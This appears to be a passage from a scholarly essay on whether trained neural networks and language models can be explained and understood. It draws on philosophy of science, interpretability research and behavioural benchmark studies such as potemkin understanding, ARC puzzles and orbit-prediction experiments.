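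Queloz and Beckmann could reply that the engineer's reason is exactly what they mean by understanding, since the formula mirrors how distance depends on time. But then EQUATION understands falling bodies, and by the same reasoning a pocket calculator understands addition. Some people will accept this, but others will conclude that the word "understand" has lost most of its usual meaning. We normally expect someone who understands a subject to be able to explain it and to notice mistakes about it, and we may hold them responsible for what they say. Queloz and Beckmann themselves warn against assuming that a model that can carry out a procedure can also explain it. Without these expectations, saying that a model understands is only a claim about which internal processes make an answer trustworthy, and a deflationist can accept that claim without using the word.

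The two sides would therefore want the same information about the doctor's model. A track record alone is not enough for an unusual patient, and a causal explanation helps only if it covers that patient. EQUATION has a one-line explanation, but nobody yet has one for most answers from a large language model.

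## Arguments about how far an undesigned system can be explained

People usually expect whoever made a machine to be able to explain it. In 1710 the Neapolitan philosopher Giambattista Vico turned this expectation into a theory of knowledge. He held that we fully know only what we have made ourselves, because whoever puts the parts together knows how they fit. Geometers can fully know triangles, since people constructed geometry from their own definitions, but only God, who made nature, can fully know it. Vico later argued that people can also understand laws and customs, because other people made them.

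Although people make language models, Vico's reasoning does not apply to them as it does to triangles and laws. It requires the maker to put the parts together, and nobody does this with a model's weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that people grow neural networks rather than build them. Developers have a maker's knowledge of the training recipe, but their knowledge of the trained model is more like that of a gardener, who can say what pruning will do to a tree but did not arrange its cells.

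Vico's principle does not quite hold even for ordinary things people make. Programmers write bugs they cannot find, and legislators pass laws with effects nobody foresaw. People also come to understand things they did not make, as when an engineer takes apart a competitor's pump. So the lack of a designer does not prove that a model cannot be explained, but it does mean that researchers must find out for themselves some things a designer could have told them.

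### What a blueprint would have answered

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. Someone taking the physical stance predicts an alarm clock's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. Someone taking the design stance assumes the clock works as its designer intended, and predicts that it will ring at seven because it was set for seven. This takes much less work than the physical stance, but the prediction can be wrong if the clock is broken. Someone taking the intentional stance treats a system as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given those beliefs and goals.

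The design stance works for a language model as a whole. A company trained it to answer questions, so we can predict that it will probably answer one. But the stance does not extend to the model's parts, because nobody chose a function for any particular neuron.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, described three levels at which one can explain a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps and how the system represents its inputs and outputs. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the steps. For a pocket calculator working out 17 + 28, the computation is addition, the algorithm might be to add the units and carry the one, and the implementation is transistors.

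Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything about a neural network at the implementation level, which consists of matrix multiplications on computer chips. Researchers do not know the algorithm. A network that answers 45 to an addition problem might carry the one, or it might combine a rough estimate of the total with a memorised table of last digits. The computational level is only partly known. Developers know that training rewarded good predictions across all kinds of text, but this does not tell them whether the network computes addition or something that matches addition only for small numbers.

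A design specification settles what counts as a fault. A calculator that gives the wrong sum is broken because it was designed to add. A trained network has no such specification, so when it gives the wrong sum, it may be following exactly the rule it learned, and its answer is a fault only relative to what people wanted it to do.

### Working systems that nobody designed

Biologists ask what body parts are for without having a blueprint. In 1628 William Harvey argued that the heart pumps blood in a circuit around the body. He tied off blood vessels to see which side swelled, and calculated that the heart moves more blood in half an hour than the body contains. Natural selection later explained why asking about function is so useful for understanding organs. Animals whose hearts pumped better left more descendants, so pumping is part of the reason hearts exist.

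Selection does not give every property a function, however. Blood is red because of the iron in haemoglobin, but the colour does not help circulation. Training similarly favours changes to the weights that lower the loss, but some of what researchers find in a network may be a side effect.

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) recommends studying complex trained systems as biologists study organisms, by dividing them into working parts, locating functions and intervening to test each hypothesis. An obvious objection is that biologists still cannot explain the brain. Kästner and Crook answer that AI researchers know how a network was made and the value of every weight, can run any experiment exactly, and can build future networks that are easier to study.

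An experiment with an electronic circuit shows how far this approach can get and where it can stall. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a program that imitates natural selection to configure a chip, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. The experiment used a corner of 100 cells, configured by a string of 1,800 bits. The task, which many people thought impossible, was to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone without a clock or any outside components, even though each cell reacts in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the tones repeat.

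The program started with 50 random strings. It tested each on the real chip, kept the best one unchanged, and bred 49 new strings from the more successful ones, with random changes. After about 4,100 generations the best circuit switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed.

To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first traced the wiring and found that only about half the cells had any path to the output. Thompson then had a program pick a cell at random, fix its output at a constant value, keep the change if it did no harm, and repeat. This left 32 cells that mattered. Some of them had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet fixing one of these ruined the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that they acted on their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. So Thompson knew what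 the circuit did and which cells it needed, but could only guess at much of the mechanism.

Thompson also explains why human designs are easier to follow. Engineers cannot think about every physical interaction in a circuit at once, so they split it into parts, restrict how the parts affect each other, and repeat this at higher levels. The restrictions are meant to make the design manageable, but they also help anyone who studies the circuit later. The evolutionary program did not need them, and neither does ordinary training, since the loss measures only the outputs. But a language model is easier to study than Thompson's circuit in one way, because all its interactions are arithmetic that researchers can record, so no part can affect another through a channel missing from the diagram.

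### The compressibility argument

Even if every interaction in a system has been recorded, there may be no explanation short enough for anyone to use. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that we should expect this. They start from the premise that people, at least so far, need a compact description of a system to understand it. Tic-tac-toe has such a description, since a player can avoid losing any of the 255,168 possible games by following three rules.

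Nobody knows of an equivalent for Go. There are about 10^1,600 reasonably likely games, assuming 800 moves with 100 options for each, so a hint that rules out half of them is essentially useless. People have long tried to distil good play into books, and the advice helps, but however many rules a player learns, the rules they haven't learned still make a difference.

Lillicrap and Kording then extend the argument from Go to everyday knowledge. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that there is a famous song about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a learner has to store them one by one. People recognise roughly 30,000 kinds of object, so a system that does as well as they do must contain a great deal of information that nobody can compress, and a simplified version of it will tend to perform worse. They conclude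 that a broadly capable network may have no compact description. The recipe for training it does have one, so they advise neuroscientists to ask how the brain learns to work before asking how it works.

They offer this as a conjecture, and accept that somebody may eventually understand a trained image classifier. But the argument has a gap between what a system knows and how it uses what it knows. Description length, which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces something, makes this gap visible. A trained model's description length can be divided roughly into two parts:

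L(model) ≈ L(procedure) + L(stored facts).

The balloon example shows that a model's knowledge is large, but not that the procedure for using it is. A directory of a million random seven-digit telephone numbers takes at least 23 million bits, because random digits do not compress. Yet the procedure for looking up a name fits in a sentence: open the directory in the middle, decide which half the name must be in, and repeat with that half. So knowledge can be incompressible even when the procedure for using it is short. If a language model works at all like this, people could understand how it stores and retrieves facts about balloons without reading the facts.

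A short program can play perfect Go by following every possible continuation to the end and choosing the move with the best guaranteed result, but it would never finish. AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind system, learned Go only by playing against itself, so its weights also have a fairly short exact description, which consists of the training code and the random numbers used in the run. Anyone with enough computing power could in principle regenerate the network from these and still not be able to say why it prefers one move to another. Lillicrap and Kording's argument therefore has to be that Go has no description that is short, quick to use and possible for a person to follow, because length alone doesn't make Go hard to explain. Their evidence is that people have tried to find such a description and failed, which is weaker than a proof.

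The curve detector in InceptionV1, an image classifier, is a partial counterexample. Lillicrap and Kording suggest that a useful description would let people write a powerful network without training it. Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and colleagues came close to this for the curve detector. It has about 50,000 weights, but a few English sentences describe its algorithm. Small line fragments combine into lines and early curves, and these combine into curves. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new curve detector by hand, and it responded to images much as the trained one did.

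Curves are a simple subject, though, and Lillicrap and Kording already accept that people can build good models of simple domains, such as the reflex that steadies the eyes when the head turns. The curve example shows that a complicated network can contain parts with short descriptions. Only further research can establish how much of the network consists of such parts.

Their advice to study the recipe is sound for anyone who wants to build a better system, but less useful to someone with questions about an existing one. The same recipe applied to different data gives a different model, and the doctor with the unexpected diagnosis is asking about one particular model.

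### Emergence and effective theories

Some scientists hope to find a level of description between the weights and the behaviour, much as physicists describe gases by temperature and pressure. Lillicrap and Kording think this comparison is misleading for brains. Gas molecules of one kind are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The weights of a trained network also differ from one another because of what the network learned.

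The physicist Philip Anderson gave the classic account of such levels in a 1972 article, "More Is Different". He accepted that everything obeys the fundamental laws of physics, but denied that anyone could work out the rest of science from those laws. Large collections of particles have properties that require their own concepts and laws, and finding these takes as much creativity as finding the fundamental ones.

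The philosopher Mark Bedau defined one version of this idea precisely. A property is weakly emergent if it follows from a system's low-level rules and starting conditions, but nobody can derive it without simulating the system step by step. Bedau's examples include the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is either live or dead. A live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead one becomes live if it has exactly three. The R-pentomino, a pattern of five live squares, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it stabilises, and the known way to find this out is to run the simulation.

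But another pattern of five squares, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one square further along a diagonal. We can therefore predict without simulation that it will be 100 squares away after 400 steps, provided nothing is in its path. Nobody knows of a similarly short theory for the first pattern, although both obey the same rules.

Emergence, as *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) defines it, makes a system easier to explain, whereas definitions that emphasise surprise make it sound like an obstacle to explanation. The paper's definition requires coarse-graining, which means replacing many low-level quantities with a few higher-level ones that still predict what the system will do. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by its mass, pressure and flow and leaves out the position of each molecule. A theory of this kind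 is called an effective theory, and lower-level details add almost nothing to its predictions. Machine-learning researchers often use "emergence" for abilities that appear suddenly in larger models, but the paper argues that a jump in a test score is not evidence of an effective theory.

They also distinguish two sources of emergent order. In "knowledge-out" emergence, simple and similar parts produce complex behaviour through simple interactions, as molecules do in a fluid. In "knowledge-in" emergence, the system takes its structure from a complex environment, as brains, economies and language models do. Knowledge-in systems can still have effective theories. Birds evolved in a complicated world, but a flock can be simulated with only three rules: each bird avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them. So Lillicrap and Kording are right that a network is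 not like a gas, but it could still have an effective theory.

What they fear could happen in a knowledge-in system. Krakauer and colleagues note that, in the extreme, a network could match every detail of its environment separately without forming any coarse-grained model of it. Its outputs might look the same either way, so researchers must examine its internal structure to find out whether it has formed such a model. Emergence blocks explanation only if no effective theory exists, and nobody has shown that language models lack one.

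Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A system has an emergent capability if it can do a task because of new coarse-grained structure inside it. It has emergent intelligence if it uses such structures to solve a broad range of problems, often by analogy, as physicists do when they apply the inverse-square law to gravity, electric charge and sound. A calculator uses efficient methods for many functions, but nobody considers it intelligent, because it cannot adapt one method into another.

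They judge that language models have at best shown emergent capability. A longer list of achievements would not by itself refute this, because the criterion concerns how a system gets its results, and a vast collection of separate methods might achieve as much as a few flexible ideas. The distinction also affects how easily people could explain a model. If a few flexible ideas produced most of its behaviour, finding them would explain a great deal, but separate methods would each need their own explanation.

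### Whether networks already contain explanations

Ayonrinde and Jaburi see reason to expect compact structure in any network that generalises. The world contains regularities, which carry over into the training data. A network that answers correctly on new cases must have learned some of them. A regularity allows a shorter description, so the network must contain structure simpler than the data. On their view, this structure is already an implicit explanation of the network's answers, and the researcher's job is to extract it.

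This conflicts less with the compressibility argument than it may seem to. A network mostly has to memorise facts about balloons, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim about compression covers only the part of the network that handles new cases. However, even a much shorter description can be too long for anyone to understand. Compressing GPT-3's 175 billion weights a thousandfold would still leave 175 million numbers.

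The structure might also involve ideas that people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model relies on it and nobody can translate it into human terms. The strong form of their conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable intelligence, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak form is that they can understand most of it.

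Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true. They also restrict the principle to an "explanatory complexity class" that they leave for others to define, so it is unclear which intelligences are suitable. Until someone defines the class, it is hard to say what would refute the strong form. The weak form has clearer consequences, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that good evidence against it should make researchers in the field reconsider what they work on.

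Kästner and Crook give some grounds for optimism, since they see inventing concepts for unfamiliar things as a normal part of science. They note that Olah's team borrowed the term "motif" from biology to describe recurring patterns of connections in InceptionV1. Standards of what is intelligible also change. Seventeenth-century physicists found it unintelligible that one body could act on another without touching it, but after Newton, physicists in the eighteenth century treated gravity as a model of good explanation. A concept that seems alien now may therefore become familiar, though not every concept necessarily will.

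### Whether complexity can make something unexplainable

According to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, the search for an explanation of a network is in one sense already over. Their indefeasibility thesis says that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the thing explained less explainable. They defend it for four standard accounts of scientific explanation. The clearest case is Carl Hempel's, in which an explanation is a valid argument from laws L and particular facts E to the event x. Suppose somebody replaces L with a long list of more detailed laws that together imply it. Then

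if L and E imply x, and L₁, …, Lₙ imply L, then L₁, …, Lₙ and E imply x.

The new argument may be tedious, but it is just as valid as the old one.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this to a network that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. The network has 18 layers and agreed with expert assessments on 77% of test images. To explain one result, a person would list the numbers that represent the image, all the weights, and the rule that the network reports the most probable class. The result follows by calculation. Erasmus and colleagues accept that nobody would understand this explanation. They conclude that complexity threatens understanding but not explanation, and they define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand.

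Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, replies that the thesis is either trivial or false. It is trivial if an explanation is whatever caused the output, known or unknown, because every output has a cause. Erasmus and colleagues themselves reject this definition, because people who ask for explainable AI want something that a person can state. But if an explanation has to be a true statement that someone can give, Páez thinks neural networks often have none.

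Páez argues that nobody can check the values in a network's hidden layers, because many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. This confuses someone who has the model with an outsider who sees only its answers. The training data do not determine the weights, and the outsider cannot work them out, but anyone who has the model can read them from a file.

A more persuasive argument relies on Hempel's requirement that laws be general, which excludes statements that merely combine a finite number of particular facts. A list of weights looks like such a statement. Erasmus and colleagues could reply that the network's function is general, because it gives an output for endlessly many images that no one has shown it. Páez compares trained models to laws of nature for this reason, which is hard to reconcile with the later claim that there is nothing general in them.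 Still, a function that applies to only one classifier is far from the laws Hempel had in mind.

Whether neural networks can be explained also depends on which account of explanation one adopts. Prasetya (2022) argues that they cannot be explained on a fifth account, in which explaining means bringing many phenomena under a few patterns of argument. Erasmus and Brunet replied, but Páez thinks their reply depends on the earlier claim about Hempel's account.

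Both sides accept that the full calculation exists and that reading it would not help a doctor or a patient, so much of their disagreement is about what should be called an "explanation". Páez proposes to drop the word and judge understanding by what people can do, such as predicting the effect of a change, fixing a fault or improving the system. This is a better guide for research because it gives a way to tell whether an explanation has succeeded. The indefeasibility thesis does make clear that nothing is missing from the full calculation, so the remaining work is to turn it into something people can use.

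### Explanations that are false in detail

Making the calculation usable nearly always makes it less accurate. Some critics think this defeats the purpose. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin points out that an explanation that matched a network perfectly would be the network, so any simpler one must sometimes be wrong. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls a stronger version of this complaint the rationalization objection. According to this objection, a simple model that works differently from the network, and sometimes gives different answers, is only an excuse for the network's decisions and provides no real understanding of them.

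Fleisher replies that scientists use false models all the time. The ideal gas law treats molecules as if they did not interact, but it predicts pressure well in ordinary conditions. Biologists explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours by using a model in which the bats reproduce asexually and their population is infinite. Without these fictions, it would be hard to see the main point, that bats that return favours do better in the long run. Such falsehoods, called idealisations, make a model simple enough to follow, mark some factors as unimportant, or set aside real influences so that one pattern stands out. A mistake can also simplify a model, so Fleisher adds that the model must predict well.

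Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that explains a single decision. It makes small changes to the input, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. Suppose a lender's network multiplies an applicant's income by their years in their job, in convenient units. An applicant with an income of 3 and 2 years in the job gets a score of 6. Near this point, the formula 2 × income + 3 × years − 6 gives almost the same scores as the network. For an income of 3.1 and 2.1 years, the network gives 6.51 and the formula gives 6.5.

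The formula misrepresents how the network works, since it adds where the network multiplies. For an applicant with an income of 6 and 4 years in the job, it gives 18 when the network gives 24. But the first applicant can use it to work out correctly how much a small rise in income would help, which may be all they need to know. An engineer who must predict the network's scores for all applicants needs to know about the multiplication. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say more generally that anyone who interprets a network does so at some chosen level of precision.

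Fleisher's reply shows that a false explanation can give understanding, but not that LIME's explanations usually do. Fleisher acknowledges that LIME and a rival method, SHAP, sometimes pick out different features as the most important in the same decision. Physicists know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, but an applicant who receives a list of important features usually can't tell how far to trust it. Anyone who can run the network can test the explanation by changing the income on the application and checking whether the score moves as the explanation implies.

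## Behavioural tests of what models understand

Most claims about what language models understand rely on the same inference a teacher makes when judging from a few answers whether a pupil understands fractions. Developers give a model a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, and treat a high score as evidence that the model understands the subject.

The inference works for people because their abilities tend to go together. As Queloz and Beckmann point out, someone who can explain a thing can usually also predict it, control it and say what would happen if it were different. An examiner who has tested one of these abilities can therefore presume the others. If a language model's abilities do not go together, a good answer to one question is much weaker evidence about the next.

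### Competence and performance

Linguists since Noam Chomsky have distinguished competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, how someone uses it on a particular occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, illustrate the difference with one student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails out of anxiety.

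In shortcut learning, the machine-learning equivalent of cheating, a system relies on a cue that happens to accompany the right answer in the data. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found an image classifier that recognised many horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a sports car, the classifier labelled the car a horse. Testing it on other photographs from the same collection could not have exposed this, because many of its horse photographs had the tag too.

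A model can also fail a test for reasons that have little to do with the ability being tested. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Such a model may be unable to answer a question about a character's beliefs in the required format, but a tester who compares probabilities may still find that it gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

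Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models almost entirely in one direction, suspecting a trick when a model does well but taking its failures at face value. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a related mistake, judging nonhumans against an inflated picture of human ability, which the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation. A linguist makes this mistake by excusing people's grammatical slips while expecting near-perfect grammar from a network.

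The distinction can be abused, since a model's defenders could dismiss every failure as mere performance. That explanation is just an excuse unless it names an obstacle and predicts that removing it will eliminate the errors.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out what an exam has to assume. Let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation f assigns 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will make the same mistake in every haiku they write. If F is the set of interpretations that people might have, a keystone is a minimal set of questions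 S such that

if f ∈ F and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers a keystone correctly must therefore understand the concept. This follows for a language model only if its possible misunderstandings also belong to F. A model that answers the keystone correctly but misinterprets the concept has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend.

To look for cases of this, Mancoridis and colleagues chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define each one, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. Each model then had to use the concepts it had defined correctly by saying whether an example was genuine, producing an example that met certain constraints, and editing an example so that it did or did not fit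 the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to produce one, and then recognised that its own words did not rhyme.

The "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 for both producing and editing them. The classification figure is twice the error rate, so the models misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate because guessing gets half the classifications right, and they wanted 1 to mean chance performance. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the doubling inflates the numbers.

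A more serious problem is that the experiment had no human comparison group, and people can also know a definition and fail to apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make, but some of their tasks were demanding. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Gemini 2.0 and Qwen2-VL failed all their game-theory generation tasks, whereas Claude 3.5 failed none of its generation tasks on psychological biases. With about ten attempts per model in each subject, it is hard to distinguish misunderstanding from failure to keep track of details.

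Another of their tests needs no human comparison. Models produced five true and five false examples of each concept and then judged them in separate queries. A model that rejects its own example is inconsistent, however hard people would find the task. The scores, which are again double the error rate, ranged from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's answers conflicted about a third of the time. Both o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.04, are reasoning models, trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer.

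A sceptic can conclude that a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could use a concept. A defender can accept this but add that the models still classified nearly three quarters of the examples correctly, so they had some ability to use the concepts. Both conclusions are about old models and may not apply to their successors.

### Definitions and their use in newer models

Beger, Yi and Mitchell ran a similar test in *PotARCin* (2026) on five newer models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. They used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. They added five tasks for each puzzle: write a program that carries out the rule, decide which of five pairs obey it, invent a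 new pair, repair a corrupted one, and find an input that could have produced a given output.

On 400 public puzzles, the models got 63–89% of the original questions right but passed all five additional tasks on 21–58% of the puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles, they passed all five on 1–8%.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a solver who passes each task 90% of the time, independently of the others, will pass all five only 59% of the time. Some of it is inconsistency between attempts. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 public puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 puzzles were on both lists. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had fully passed and retested it in two ways. Five different tasks exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, and five attempts at the same kind of task did so in 20.2%. Using a rule in different ways was harder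 than using it repeatedly in the same way, but only by about five percentage points.

They also report that models often contradict rules they have stated correctly. On the public puzzles, when a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, the wrong answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. Agreement should be rare in these cases, because a correct program follows the true rule and a wrong answer breaks it. The more interesting finding is that a model could write the rule correctly and still make such errors. But each task began in a new conversation, so the model had to work out the rule again and may have found a different one.

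If these gaps are failures of performance, more time to reason should reduce them. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares how well models judge whether answers are acceptable with how well they list acceptable answers. On simple algorithmic tasks with reasoning off, GPT-5.1 was 26 percentage points better at judging than at listing. Turning reasoning on reduced the gap to less than one point. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap fell from 8 points to 3.5. Both models had a large gap on code with reasoning off.

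Reasoning does not always help. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models noticed when technical definitions had been altered. Both reasoning models accepted 78 false definitions that at least one of the other models rejected, and every model accepted another 69. One of these 69 defined "conversational" as describing a system in which "the interaction resembles a human dialog", leaving out that the interaction is between the system and its user. Many people would probably accept that definition too, so accepting it is weak evidence that the models do not understand the word.

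### The orbit experiment

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) tests whether a network trained to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

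One study trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million weights and learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit.

Their test, the inductive bias probe, examines how a network generalizes from a small amount of new data. Someone who knows Newton's law and sees a few gravitational forces will use it to work out the others. The network should do the same if it has learned Newtonian mechanics. Vafa and colleagues first made 100 small datasets in which the answers depended in a simple way on the true state of each system, such as its masses, positions and velocities. They then trained a separate copy of the network further on each dataset. These copies often gave similar answers for very different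 states and different answers for similar ones.

They then trained the network further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which Newton's law gives as

F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what law the network's predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers. It returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. None was Newton's law. As a check, they also gave the true states to a simple method that predicts each force from the two most similar known cases. From that method's predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law all five times.

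A planet's mass hardly affects its path around a much heavier sun, so it might be impossible to work out the force from the path alone. To allow for this, Vafa and colleagues gave the network two correct forces from each test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, and its predictions did not follow Newton's law either.

In a much smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received five orbits with 450 positions each and the force at ten of those positions. Most of their predictions of the force at the remaining positions were poor. But the prompt did not label the numbers as forces, so the models first had to recognise that Newton's law was relevant. A model that can state and use the law might still miss this.

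In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network began training with no information that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001. Even after training, its representations of the bins gave only a rough map of space, and it could not calculate forces accurately without accurate distances.

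Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that the networks would learn to cope with small errors. They then varied how many past positions a network could use. When it could use 100, linear formulas recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the forces less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they recovered the forces better (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9). Newton's method needs just two positions, because together they give a planet's location and velocity.

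So the law a network learned depended on a choice in the training recipe. The network with the longer history was also better at predicting orbits far ahead, so it had learned something true and useful about them. The simulation Vafa and colleagues used left out the planets' pull on one another, which made every orbit an exact ellipse, so Newton's law could not have predicted the orbits any better than Kepler's ellipses did.

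Liu and colleagues agree with sceptics that near-perfect prediction does not show that a network has found the underlying law. Defenders can still attribute the failure to a particular recipe rather than a general limit on transformers. However, Liu and colleagues looked for forces in the activations and did not repeat the original test, so their Newtonian network might also fail to apply the law to new tasks.

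Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in networks trained on moves in the board game Othello. These networks nearly always predicted legal moves, but when they had to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong one that allowed the same legal moves. They had learned about as much of the position as they needed for prediction. Training on moves still helped with other tasks, such as telling which player had more pieces. A transformer trained on moves first reached 95.6% accuracy on this task, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

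### Changing a problem's surface

Another way to detect shortcuts is to change a problem's wording and numbers but keep its structure. A model that calculates the cost of five apples from the price of one should do equally well when the apples become pencils and the prices change, but a model that relies on familiar wording or numbers may not. *GSM-Symbolic*, an early test of this kind, used templates to vary school mathematics problems and found that small changes could lower the accuracy of the models of the time.

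The reverse test keeps a problem's surface but changes its structure, so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe an example that Tomer Ullman published in 2023. In the original story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 solved the original but often still answered that the person would believe the transparent bag contained chocolate. Ullman concluded that language models probably lacked a theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what others think.

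In 2025 Pi and colleagues argued that many of these errors came from failing to infer what a person can see in a transparent bag, rather than from failing to reason about beliefs. When they spelled out what transparency implied for the person in the story, many of the errors disappeared. Anyone who blames a model's errors on performance rather than a lack of competence needs to do the same, by identifying an obstacle and showing that the model does better without it. Several different gaps in knowledge can produce a wrong answer to an altered problem, so the answer alone doesn't show which gap caused it.

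Newer models do better on such tests, though not uniformly. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) finds that reasoning makes models less sensitive to changes in the task. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) compares how well models recognise what a character thinks with how well they apply that knowledge. The gap between the two was large on one benchmark and at most 8.5 percentage points on another. On a third, a Qwen model was better at applying the knowledge than at recognising it. Better prompts narrowed the gap.

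Beger and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on ten fresh versions of each of 20 puzzles it had fully passed. It failed at least one version of 15 of the puzzles. But the programs it wrote for the same rules never failed, even on thousands of new grids. So GPT-5.4 could write down a fully general rule and still make mistakes when applying the rule itself, as people who know how to do long multiplication also do.

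Failures on problems with no valid answer are harder to excuse in this way. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) includes questions with a false premise, such as one about the forces left in a structure after a load that would have made it collapse. Seven models each solved at least 22 of 25 difficult problems, but together they missed 43 false premises in easier ones. In 25 of those cases, the model did not examine the premise. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports a similar gap between models' ability to solve valid problems and their ability to reject invalid ones. An ordinary exam would not reveal this weakness, because its questions nearly always have answers.

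### Uneven ability as evidence

AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades, yet strong models still overlook impossible premises in routine engineering problems. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, describes two opposite reactions to such uneven results, both of which assume that understanding is all or nothing. One is to ask how a model could succeed without genuine understanding, and the other is to ask how it could fail if it had any.

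Some sceptical predictions have turned out to be wrong. A language model's correct proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before refutes the claims that such models can only repeat or lightly rearrange memorised answers and that training on text cannot produce long chains of exact reasoning. Keller and Eisenmann cite gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI has since gone well beyond competition problems.

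Other sceptical claims do not depend on how well a model performs. They include Searle's and Block's arguments and the view that understanding requires conscious experience. A new proof or a silly mistake by a model is not evidence for or against them.

A single mistake is weak evidence of a complete lack of understanding, since good mathematicians also make mistakes in arithmetic. Failures are better evidence against assuming that success in one task will carry over to another. *BilliardPhys-Bench* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 was good at predicting where billiard balls would end up but weak at working out what happened on the way. A version that reasoned for longer was more balanced. Someone who checked only the predicted final positions would have overestimated how well the standard version could follow the collisions.

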